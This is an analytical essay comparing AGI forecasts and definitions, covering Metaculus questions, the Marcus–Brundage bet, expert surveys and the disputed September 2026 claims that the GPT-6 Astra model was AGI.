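In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, counted three of the four "weakly general" conditions as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the pronoun puzzles and GPT-4 with the exam, which left only the Atari game.

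The count is generous because it combines results from three models, though a newer model could presumably do all three things. The Turing test is a bigger problem, because GPT-4.5's 73% success rate came from five-minute chats with students and paid participants. Metaculus's administrators read the Loebner condition as requiring well-informed judges who try to expose the machine, since judges at earlier contests had used pronoun puzzles to do so. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) called this the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only adversarial one.

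The exam condition also no longer suits current language models. Developers train them on much of the internet, which contains far more than ten SAT exams, and rarely publish what they used. A model that can prove new theorems might not qualify because its training data included too many SAT exams.

None of this requires an ability that the systems of late 2026 obviously lack. GPT-6 Astra learned hidden ARC games in fewer actions than most people needed, so the Atari game may remain unsolved mainly because nobody has tried it properly, although a real-time game is awkward for a model that stops to think. For the "general" question, the most likely obstacle is the model car, because robots have improved more slowly than chatbots. The exam questions and programming problems date from 2020 and 2021, and their designers had much weaker models in mind.

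A question with several conditions also resolves later than its separate parts would suggest, because it has to wait for the slowest one. If $p_i(t)$ is the chance that a system has met condition $i$ by date $t$, and the conditions are independent, then

$$P(\text{all four by } t)=p_1(t)\,p_2(t)\,p_3(t)\,p_4(t).$$

If a question requires four independent conditions, each with a 50% chance of being met by 2030, the chance that all four are met by then is only about 6%. For that chance to reach 50%, each condition would need a chance of about 84%. Real conditions are not independent, since better models help with most of them, so the true chance of meeting all four is higher than this calculation gives. But a robot's dexterity may not improve at the same pace as its knowledge of chemistry.

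### How the dates moved

In early 2020, forecasters expected a weakly general system around 2051. The Decoder later reported a median forecast of January 2026, about 25 years earlier. The table gives more recent medians.

| Date of the forecast | "Weakly general" | "General" |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| June 2025 | February 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
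| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| December 2026 | – | April 2030 |

In the listings from the second half of 2026, Metaculus had resolved neither question, and the "general" one was still open in early December.

In June 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for the "weakly general" question was 7 February 2027. A year later, the median had slipped by more than 16 months to 23 June 2028, even though AI had improved a great deal. Forecasters had probably learned how long an unglamorous test can go without anyone running it, in which case the date partly measures that delay.

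The "general" median went from 4 April 2030 to the middle of 2033 and back to 15 April 2030, a net change of eleven days in almost two years. These moves are small compared with the forecasters' uncertainty. In the second half of 2026, the middle 50% of their forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

A third Metaculus question asks how long after a weakly general system the first superintelligent AI will arrive, and its median was about 28 months. Counting from September 2027, that puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the first "general" system. Medians from different groups of forecasters don't strictly add up, and only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for the "general" one. Still, the simplest explanation is that many forecasters regard the model car and the formal tests as a separate hurdle from intelligence.

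Questions with identical criteria can still produce different dates. The betting site Manifold copied the harder question, and its version, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, gives an expected date in 2036. That date is an average rather than a median. If three people answer 2028, 2030 and 2050, the median is 2030 but the average is 2036, because the one late answer raises the average.

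### The Marcus and Brundage wager

Metaculus tries to leave as little as possible to judgement. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a bet in December 2024 that relies on it. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks and leaves the verdict to a panel of judges with broad discretion. If AI systems can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses.

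Four of the tasks are ones they would expect of ordinary adults:

- follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions
- read a new novel and answer questions about its plot and characters that go beyond the literal text
- write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious made-up facts
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours

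Two need an expert:

- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description

And four would stretch the best humans:

- write Pulitzer-level books
- write Oscar-level screenplays
- make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-level scientific discoveries
- turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

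For the books, screenplays and discoveries, the wager allows little or no human involvement.

An earlier list, in Marcus and Wadhwa (2022), included working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, but Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks because they did not want their bet to depend on robot hardware. They allow some tailoring to each task, using about $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of work, so long as the result isn't ten completely separate systems. The looser wording lets the judges ignore an accident such as the SAT rule, but it also means that an outsider can't predict how they will rule.

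Anyone who risks 10 to win 1 should be more than 91% sure of winning. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning. They were much more confident about the separate tasks, which had a slightly later deadline, giving 99% to the novel and 90% to the proofs before 2030. Forecasters again rated a bundle of tasks far less likely than its parts, though the bet's earlier deadline also explains some of the difference.

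Nobody has settled how many of the tasks the systems of 2026 can do. The AGI Society included the list in its September comparison and notes that Marcus cited it in reply to Jensen Huang's claim that AGI had arrived. Public evidence is fairly good for two tasks. Many of OpenAI's October papers came with computer-checkable code, which suggests that turning proofs into such code is now routine, although the wager requires success on 20 papers out of 20. Results on the ARC games suggest that learning a new video game is also within reach, at least if the game is slow and simple. A third task, Nobel-level science, is arguable, because mathematics has no Nobel Prize and the judges would have to decide whether a proof about fluids is a paradigm shift.

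People use chatbots every day for the tasks involving films, novels, obituaries, briefs and code, but that doesn't show that chatbots are as reliable as the bet requires. A strict judge might therefore credit AI with two tasks and a generous one with eight, even if neither claims that it can write a Pulitzer-level book or an Oscar-level screenplay. If it can do neither of those, it must manage all of the others, including the scientific discovery. One reader commented under the bet that the three tasks about books, screenplays and discoveries verge on superintelligence. That reader has a point, because the bet requires eight tasks and only seven remain without these three.

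### What 2,778 researchers predicted

Wording matters even more in surveys of experts, which usually have no judges because nobody plans to score the answers. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal during the previous year. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports their answers to two questions about machines overtaking humans altogether.

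One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. The other was about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2116. For both questions, respondents were told to exclude work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

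An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, and perhaps earlier, because people do many tasks outside any job. Yet respondents put full automation about 70 years later, and the 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than 60 years.

The survey's design rules out some explanations. The software assigned questions at random, so the 1,714 people who answered about tasks should have been much like the 774 who answered about occupations. Each person gave three estimates, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's estimates and averaged the curves. The published date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

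The survey also used two answer formats. Half of the respondents received probabilities and estimated the years. The other half received years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and estimated the probabilities. The 50% point for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away (2040) in the first group and 34 years away (2057) in the second, although both groups were given the same definition. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers with equal weight.

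Effects like this can be enormous when the event is unlikely. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes an earlier survey about human extinction by 2100. When respondents gave a percentage, the median was 5%. When they gave a "1 in X" chance and saw example probabilities, the median was roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower.

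Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the 70-year gap, but they suggest several candidates:

- Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. To explain 70 years, a great many researchers would have to expect a catastrophe, so this seems weak.
- Respondents may have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations. But they also had to name a job that would be among the last to go, and the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Plainly many of them were not thinking about plumbers.
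- Despite the instructions, people may have pictured occupations disappearing, which takes much longer than building a machine that could replace them.
- Before the question about all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one, and then the job that would hold out longest. Anyone who has just imagined the hardest case will find "all" more demanding than someone who reads "every task" and moves on.

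The last two seem the most plausible. The survey can't separate them because all the differences occurred together. Researchers could separate them with a new survey that asks about occupations both with and without the preliminary questions.

A third method gave a median of 19 years, much closer to the 24 for high-level machine intelligence than to the 93 for full automation. Respondents estimated how far their own area had already come towards human level, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues projected that rate of progress forward in the journal version of the paper. The result mildly supports the earlier date, though reaching human level in one research area requires less than outperforming humans at every task.

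The researchers' forecast was far too late on at least one question with a clear answer. In 2023 they gave AI an even chance of solving a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, within about 27 years. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that more than 1,000 researchers in a December 2024 survey put the date at about 2054. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations came in September 2026. Todd also compares forecasts of benchmarks, revenue and other measures over 18 months, and finds that nearly everyone expected progress to be slower than it was, while the leaders of AI companies expected it to be a little faster. These errors are a reason to move the 2047 date earlier, but not to any particular year.

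### The expert panel of 2026

A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), covers answers from April and May 2026. The institute regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in the industry and "superforecasters", who have excellent records at prediction. The survey defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost up to five times as much to run as the human labour.

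The panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

The headline "Experts expect AGI by 2050" would leave out the "if". Someone who holds both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%. Their estimate would reach 50% in about 2057, assuming a straight line between the two later dates.

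The criterion also depends on the panellists agreeing, which could happen later than the technology arrives. A footnote in the same post sets a different standard: AI has to outperform the *top* human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The best person alive can be far better than someone at the 90th percentile, as in chess.

This definition is easier to meet than the one in the 2023 survey because it drops physical work, accepts a system that beats nine professionals in ten, and allows it to cost more than they do. The panel also answered two and a half years later, after rapid progress, yet its date is later than 2047. So definitions don't explain every difference between timelines. The panel included economists and policy researchers, who may be more cautious than people who build AI, and the way the institute split the question may also have mattered.

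### Comparing timelines

Before comparing two published timelines, readers need to know what each one predicts. On the same day in the second half of 2026, one newspaper could have reported that Metaculus forecast general AI for September 2027, and another that it forecast general AI for November 2030. The two forecasts are consistent because the earlier date is for a system that passes some tests with text and a screen, while the later date is for one that can also build a model car and withstand two hours of hostile questioning.

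The abbreviation HLMI also means different things in different surveys. In the AI Impacts survey, it stands for high-level machine intelligence, and the median forecast is 2047. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses it for human-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that is better than humans at every *cognitive* task, and reports a median of 2030 from the people who took its 2025 survey. This definition leaves out physical work and cost, which brings the date closer. The date is probably also earlier because the respondents volunteered for a survey about fast AI progress.

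The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) wrote that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI development. By its arrival they mean roughly the point at which an AI company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human team in the world without AI. The table lists their forecast alongside the others.

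| Forecast | What has to happen | Physical work? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers replace the best human ones at an AI company | no | probably 2027 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general", second half of 2026 | one system passes four tests | no | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, "general", December 2026 | one system passes four harder tests | yes | April 2030 |
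| Grace and colleagues, tasks, 2023 | machines can do every task better and more cheaply | yes | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | most of a panel agrees that AI on the market beats most professionals at desk work | no | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Grace and colleagues, occupations, 2023 | machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | yes | 2116 |

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts forecasts from more than a dozen people and organisations under a shared definition, that machines can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than humans. FutureSearch calls the fit "a bit of a stretch" for some of them. If the Metaculus line comes from its "general" question, it covers more than purely cognitive work, because that question includes a robot. The chart is safer for tracking how one forecaster's date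 changes than for comparing forecasters, as long as that forecaster keeps the same definition. Everyone on the chart who updated their forecast between January and April 2026 moved their date closer.

Different definitions explain only some of the disagreement. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is compatible with the panel's 2050, because an AI could be brilliant at AI research well before it beat most lawyers, accountants and managers. But Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate *all* white-collar work, and better than top experts at virtually everything, will arrive before 2028. The panel's median views imply only a 20% chance of AI meeting a lower standard, the 90th percentile, by 2039.

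A few details of wording could explain part of the gap. A company might build such a system and not sell it, so it would not meet the panel's definition, and the panellists might take years to agree. Lifland and colleagues also wrote six months later, after METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. These differences could account for the rest of the gap only if the panellists were very slow or the company very secretive. The forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, and one side will have much stronger evidence by the end of 2027.

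## GPT-6 Astra in September 2026: one system under several definitions

In the first week of September 2026, two of the most prominent people in the AI industry said that AGI had arrived. Neither named a definition, a test or a threshold, whereas forecasters who ask when AGI will arrive write down what would count as AGI.

### Four days of statements

Shortly before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its chief executive, Sam Altman, played the term down. On the podcast *Sources* he called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). (A Chinese commentary, 虎嗅网's *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (2026), has him stopping just short of the second phrase.)

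On Thursday 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, briefed reporters on the new model and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era." He said that people looking back in a few years would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and added, "I think it might be about this model." *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He told the Washington Post's reporter his own view, "I think we're there", according to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026). When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, referring to the old agreement with Microsoft, and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler quotes this exchange from The New Stack in *OpenAI's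 AGI Eras Tour*.

Brockman had explained himself at more length in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold".

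On a Sunday in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted that "AGI has arrived". He had told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March that it had been achieved (Kahn 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*). Hours after the September post, Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

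ARC Prize, whose games produced Astra's most famous score, called the model meaningful progress but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told the same publication that the claims went far too quickly from results on particular tests to the arrival of a new era.

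### Who would be right under which definition

Nearly all of these people could be right, depending on what AGI means.

| Speaker | Claim | Right if AGI means | Wrong if AGI means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | the term is irrelevant | a trigger in the Microsoft contract | the threshold in OpenAI's charter, on which the company's promises depend |
| Brockman | AGI is here, perhaps since Astra | learning unfamiliar games on a screen as efficiently as people do | outperforming humans at most economically valuable work |
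| Huang | AGI has arrived | passing most written exams | learning any skill a human can |
| Marcus | Astra has not been shown to be AGI | full marks in ten cognitive abilities | attempting any task a user can describe |
| ARC Prize | Astra's score does not establish AGI | learning any skill a human can | succeeding at ARC's own games |
| Walsh | Astra has not matched all human cognitive abilities, so it is not AGI | matching every one of them | doing almost all cognitive tasks, as Chen and colleagues judge it |

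Most definitions that count Astra as AGI also count earlier models, which complicates Brockman's claim that Astra might be the first. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought AGI had arrived by 2023, and Chen and colleagues declared in *Nature* that it had arrived seven months before Astra was released. If either standard is right, AGI exists, as Brockman says, but Astra was not the first. To support his claim, he needs a standard that Astra meets and the models of July did not.

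Learning hidden games is one such standard. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Brockman's own candidate was computer use. He told Stratechery that from its earliest days OpenAI had imagined an AI that sees the pixels on a screen, works the keyboard and mouse, and can therefore take on anything people do with a computer. Until recently, engineers had to write a separate connector for each program they wanted an AI to operate, and many programs offered no way to attach one. A system that uses the same screen people use needs no connectors. This is a sensible account of breadth, and it explains why Astra might feel like a turning point to someone who has wanted such a system since 2015. But computer use is little evidence of level, since a system that can open an accounting program may still be unable to do the accounts.

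Astra does not meet the standard for AGI in OpenAI's charter. It completed about 21% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*, also noticed that one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work was missing from the launch, an awkward omission when the charter defines AGI by economic work. OpenAI's looser definition, systems "generally smarter than humans", can't settle whether Astra qualifies until someone answers Johnson's questions: which humans, smarter at what, and with which tools?

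Whether AI has crossed "most people's AGI threshold" depends on what people think, so a pollster could test it. This is close to defining AGI as AI that has come far enough for people to argue heatedly about who is smarter. By that definition, the September dispute was itself evidence for Brockman's claim. 虎嗅网 argues instead that the dispute proves AI hasn't crossed the line, because otherwise the dispute would have stopped. That follows only if AGI means AI so far ahead of everyone that nobody can deny it. But its commentary is right about OpenAI's inconsistency. The company's executives had given three different answers about AGI: that it would arrive by the end of the year, that they were 80% of the way there, and that it was already here as a spiritual concept.

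Huang has been more specific in the past. In 2024, according to 虎嗅网, he said that AI might reach AGI within five years if AGI meant passing almost every test people have designed for one another. Astra would presumably pass most written exams, but those tests also include driving tests and practical exams for surgeons. His statement in March that AGI had arrived is a bigger problem. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that he then pointed to the popularity of AI agents. Either those agents were AGI, in which case it did not arrive with Astra, or he was wrong in March and has not explained what changed.

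Marcus was right about the missing definitions. His "no evidence" was a fair criticism of Huang's short post but would be an unfair one of Astra. Three days earlier, he had written in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that Astra looked like a genuine advance. He questioned how robust its abilities would prove on open-ended tasks. Forrester accuses him of moving the goalposts, because he helped to write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues and then answered Huang with the ten harder tasks from his bet with Brundage. The dates don't support this, since the bet was made in December 2024, ten months before the definition. The definition would not clearly have favoured Huang either, because it requires long-term memory and a grader might not count Astra's saved notes.

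Johnson does not believe that Astra has achieved AGI, because there is no sufficiently stable definition to judge it by. But that reason supports giving no verdict rather than a negative one, since without such a definition nobody can say whether Astra is AGI.

Walsh's prediction is much easier to check, because one example would confirm it. He may well be right, given how uneven these systems are. But most eight-year-olds do some things better than most adults, such as picking up the accent of a new country, and nobody concludes that adults lack general intelligence. A trivial failure would refute the claim that Astra matches *all* human cognitive abilities, but it would matter less to Chen and colleagues, who require almost all.

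### A declaration with a definition

Unlike Huang and Brockman, Forrester, a research firm that advises businesses, judged Astra by a definition of AGI it had already given. In August 2025 it had defined AGI as software that autonomously pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building software tools. It also described four stages of AGI, the lowest being "competent". In September 2026 it announced that Astra had reached this stage and that AGI was therefore here.

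Of the three abilities, Forrester finds tool-building the clearest, because Astra wrote its own Python libraries in the middle of a game without anyone asking. Learning passes "just barely", because Astra loses what it learns when the session ends. Forrester considers collaboration the weakest, because models ask clarifying questions unreliably and don't adapt to a colleague over months.

Forrester deserves credit for writing down its criteria a year in advance. But its definition of AGI requires software that acts autonomously across domains, while its first stage, "competent" AGI, only requires a system to work effectively within one specific domain under close supervision. A system could therefore reach the first stage without meeting the definition. Forrester also says that this stage came a year earlier than anybody had thought possible, although its own forecast was 2026 to 2030.

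### From 97.6% to 41.4%

Astra's results vary widely outside the ARC games. OpenAI reported these figures, most of which are given here as the AGI Society lists them. The 100% figure comes from OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | exploit flaws in software | 100% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% |
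| OSWorld 2.0 | operate ordinary computer programs | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | carry out complex professional tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | finish jobs by typing commands | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | answer very hard expert questions | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | run office workflows | 41.4% |

虎嗅网 attributes the spread to whether a task has clear rules and an answer that someone can verify. Astra does extremely well on tasks with both, and often fails when the process is long and the goal is vague. Marcus also expected Astra to do best where answers can be verified. Verification can help because a model that can tell a right answer from a wrong one can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in four attempts is $1-0.5^4$, or 94%. If the model can't tell good attempts from bad ones, four attempts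 are no better than one. Developers can also train models more easily on verifiable tasks.

The explanation doesn't cover the whole table. The questions in Humanity's Last Exam have short answers that a grader can mark right or wrong, and a computer can check the jobs in Terminal-Bench, yet Astra scored under 60% on both. Benchmark designers choose how hard to make their tests, so percentages from different benchmarks aren't on a common scale. Hardly any human could score 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench would be a serious weakness if ordinary office staff would score 95%, but nearly equal to their performance if they would score 45%. Without human baselines, a list of scores can show that a model's performance is uneven, but not where it is below human level.

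How long Astra can work alone depends just as much on the standard. 虎嗅网 gives 12 hours for jobs that it finishes successfully half the time, and only 70 minutes for jobs where it succeeds 80% of the time. If Astra's failures were like punctures, equally likely in every hour of work, its chance of completing a job of $t$ hours would be

$$P(t)=2^{-t/12}.$$

By this formula, Astra should have an 80% success rate on jobs of up to 3.9 hours and 93% on jobs of 70 minutes. Its actual success rate on short jobs is lower, so some of them must be hard for reasons other than length. An employer who sees Astra finish a day's work therefore can't conclude that it will get a one-hour task right.

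### Tests that nobody had run

The AGI Society runs the conference and journal of the field that grew up around Goertzel's use of the term "AGI". On 10 September it compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed, starting from the view that no test for AGI is generally accepted.

The Society marks some tests using evidence from Astra's predecessors. These include the Turing test and the Lovelace test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain by how they built it. The Lovelace test made sense for programs that people wrote line by line. But the developers of a large language model can seldom explain why it produced one sentence and not another, so the test now seems too easy to pass.

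Results from older models are reasonable evidence about a newer one, but they don't always carry over. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI staff had painstakingly written instructions showing earlier models how to do things properly, and that some of these made Astra's results worse. If an older model passed a test with a carefully written prompt, as GPT-4.5 did with its teenage persona, researchers would have to rerun the test on Astra to know how it would do.

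Most of the remaining tests require a body or a lot of time. They include the coffee test, a "robot student" that takes university courses alongside people, Nilsson's employment test, and the Piaget-MacGyver Room, where a machine has to solve problems with whatever objects it finds there. Astra's published results cover reasoning, browsing, software, cybersecurity, science and professional work, all done on a computer. Nobody had tested whether it could control a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen, as the coffee test requires.

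A test that hasn't been run is not evidence for either side. Astra might fail the coffee test because the robot's hands are clumsy, which would be little evidence about its reasoning, and people who limit AGI to cognitive work would ignore the result. The student test is a more interesting omission, because much of a degree now takes place online and needs no robot, and the test would show whether Astra keeps what it learns from one month to the next. But a test lasting one university term would have taken longer than Astra's time as OpenAI's newest model, since the company had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November.

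### The model on sale and the model in the laboratory

Within days of the two declarations, OpenAI announced its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. The proof came from a different model, more capable than Astra, that OpenAI had not released. Astra put the proof into a form that a computer could check, and verified it. The announcement could easily be mistaken for confirmation of what Brockman and Huang had said about Astra. The AGI Society therefore warns against crediting one system with the work of several.

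The caution matters most for claims of generality, because they are about the range of a single system. Without it, a company could claim to have AGI by combining the results of one model that proves theorems, another that passes for human and a third that drives a car. Metaculus requires a unified system for the same reason.

Whether the proof is relevant depends on what Brockman meant by "we're there". Axios reports that he believed *OpenAI* had reached AGI, and his remark about the model was more tentative. If the claim is about the company, then its best internal model is the right one to examine, and the proof is strong evidence of what that model can do in mathematics. But outsiders couldn't test the internal model on office work or a new game, so they couldn't measure its breadth. Claims about unreleased models are the hardest to check, but they may also be the most likely to be true,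 because a company's strongest systems are the ones it hasn't released.

The name "Astra" covers versions that differ in what they will do. OpenAI classed Astra as its first model able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without step-by-step guidance, so it limited what customers could do with it. According to Forlini, the version for ordinary subscribers refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks. It would presumably refuse much of the benchmark on which Astra scored 100%. When Brockman invited users to judge for themselves whether Astra was AGI, the version they could use was therefore less capable than the one in OpenAI's table of results.

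### Stronger models by November

Astra did not lead on performance tests for long. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 completed almost twice as many of the freelance projects as Astra had, and both it and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the original Astra on the ARC games with the standard harness. Forrester had already been willing to call Claude Fable "competent AGI" too, given the right harness. Anyone who counted Astra as AGI because of its scores should also count these systems. None of them yet met the charter's definition, though the gap had narrowed considerably in two months.

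Dating AGI to 3 September therefore looks rather arbitrary. Brockman conceded as much when he told reporters that it had come in bits and pieces. According to Huxiu (虎嗅网), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, expects AGI to blend so smoothly into existing growth that nobody will find the turning point, even afterwards.

### Who gains from saying so

OpenAI gains customers, recruits and investors if people believe it has built AGI. Until April 2026, it also had a reason to be careful about declaring AGI, because a clause in its contract with Microsoft meant that a declaration could have changed what it owed Microsoft. Now that the clause is gone, Siegler sees the term as pure marketing, which OpenAI may as well use to its advantage. He also thinks the declaration was a mistake, because people who hear that AGI has arrived and see nothing change overnight will like AI even less.

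Nvidia sells the chips. In September 2025 it and OpenAI announced a letter of intent for OpenAI to install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems, with Nvidia investing up to $100 billion in OpenAI as they were installed. 虎嗅网 points out that Huang's announcement also mentioned the Nvidia machines that trained Astra and the next chips due to come online, which suggests that more spending on chips will bring more intelligence. Forrester ended its declaration by inviting clients to book a guidance session.

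Sceptics have interests too. Marcus has warned since August 2023 that generative AI might be a financial dud, and he repeated his doubts about its reliability and profits in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026) on 13 November. Admitting that AGI had arrived would embarrass him. But he has also campaigned for almost a decade for AI that builds symbolic models of the world, and he called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that Astra did so. Astra's success therefore helps his reputation in some ways. ARC Prize exists to measure the gap between AI and AGI, and would need a new purpose if the gap closed.

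None of this makes anyone wrong, but it does affect how much weight their claims deserve. Huang would probably have welcomed the arrival of AGI whether or not Astra deserved the label, as his statement in March suggests, so his post is almost no evidence about the model. ARC Prize's results are better evidence, because it ran the hidden games itself and the score is the same whoever quotes it. OpenAI's own figures fall somewhere in between. There is no particular reason to think they are false, but the company chose which ones to publish.

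Investors also have a stake in being right, and they hardly reacted. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports economists' view that an approaching explosion of growth should show up in real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more. A standard formula for this is

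$$r=\rho+\theta g,$$

where $r$ is the real interest rate, $\rho$ is how impatient people are, $g$ is the expected growth of consumption per person, and $\theta$ is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With $\rho=1\%$ and $\theta=1$, expected growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 10% gives 11%. A market that believed in the second figure would look very different from the one Huang posted into. So investors did not expect AGI in the sense of explosive economic growth, or did not expect it soon. They may be mistaken, and their calm is no evidence about whether Astra can learn a new game or use a spreadsheet.
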